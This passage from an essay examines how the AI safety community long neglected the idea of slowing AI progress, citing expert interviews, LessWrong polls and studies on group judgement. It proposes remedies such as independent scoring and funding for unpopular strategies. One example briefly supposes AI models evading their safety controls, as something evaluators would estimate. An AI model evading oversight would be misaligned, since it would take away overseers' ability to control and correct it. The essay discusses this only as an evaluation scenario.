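The best evidence of a failure is that Grace's examples were old. People could have noticed before ChatGPT that governments had restricted vaccines and cloning, and the April 2022 post came more than seven months before ChatGPT's release. Grace agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. A year after writing *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, its author recalled that people had rejected the idea for some good reasons and many that "in hindsight looked pretty dumb".

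*What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* summarises interviews with 17 AI safety experts that support the same conclusion. Four thought that many people in the field did not think enough for themselves, and some of these four worried about deference to a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Three said the movement had underestimated public support and policy. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US suspected that people favoured technical solutions because they enjoyed technical work. The interviewer asked specifically about mistakes and did not raise every topic with everyone, so these numbers do not measure how common the complaints were.

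The case for the old view is that a campaign would probably have failed. In 2018 few voters or ministers were interested in advanced AI, and campaigners had no product like ChatGPT to point to. One commenter on the interviews argued that the early members were so bad at politics that their efforts might have made matters worse. Dissent was also well received once somebody voiced it. On LessWrong, the April 2022 post has 679 points and Grace's essay has 551. A group that punishes dissenters would not vote this way, although voting is easier than arguing with a friend who works at a laboratory.

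Opinion in the community changed, but members did not all adopt the same new view. Of the 17 experts, three thought that calling for a pause was a mistake, and one supported a pause. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a LessWrong poll, the most popular option was to pause now if the whole world did, and a unilateral pause had almost no support. People therefore still worried about coordination, but they had begun to treat it as a problem to work on.

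For much of this period it was reasonable to think a slowdown was unlikely to succeed, but deciding to leave the question almost unexamined was unreasonable. The case resembles Zollman's four researchers more than Janis's advisers. Everyone worked on what looked most promising, so nobody produced evidence about the alternative, and the lack of evidence made it look unpromising. Friendship with people at the laboratories probably made this worse by giving people a reason not to examine the question. Ben Cottier, one of the interviewees, thought the field should have been better prepared for when the risk became a mainstream subject.

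Some reluctance remained after the taboo had faded. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* still reported "surprisingly little" talk of making a pause a priority. Tegmark wrote that someone at a leading AI company would have signed a 2025 statement against superintelligence if not for fear of the professional consequences. This is one second-hand report, but it describes the kind of self-censorship Janis had in mind, in this case arising from an employment tie rather than a friendship.

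### Ways to keep both benefits

The best-tested remedy is to separate people part of the time. In *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018), Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of points. In some groups, members saw one another's answers constantly, in some never, and in some only now and then. The groups with occasional contact found the best route about as often as people working alone, and their average answer was about as good as that of groups in constant contact.

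A foundation could easily have each reviewer write down a score before seeing anyone else's. AI laboratories could do the same with safety. Evaluators at three companies could each record the probability that a new model would evade its controls, and only then compare notes. Executives would then know how much the evaluators agreed before trying to coordinate a response. This has little value if all three evaluators rely on the same test, because their errors will be correlated even if they never talk to one another.

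There is less direct evidence for the benefits of separate funders, as nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on foundations. But the formula for correlated advisers suggests that the benefit would depend on how correlated the funders' errors are. Two funders whose errors correlate at 0.8 are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones, while two whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to 1.7. A second large foundation that hires its grantmakers from the first, a concern in the debate about AI safety donors, may therefore add little independent judgement even if it adds a lot of money.

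Simulations support the remedy that Rosenstock and colleagues prefer, which is to keep somebody working on the unpopular option. It does not require anyone to cut ties or withhold results. A funder could reserve a small share of its budget for strategies its own staff doubt, and set in advance how much contrary evidence would end the funding. Some of that money would go to bad ideas. But in Zollman's example, one researcher who kept testing the new treatment would have given the other three a chance to learn that it worked.
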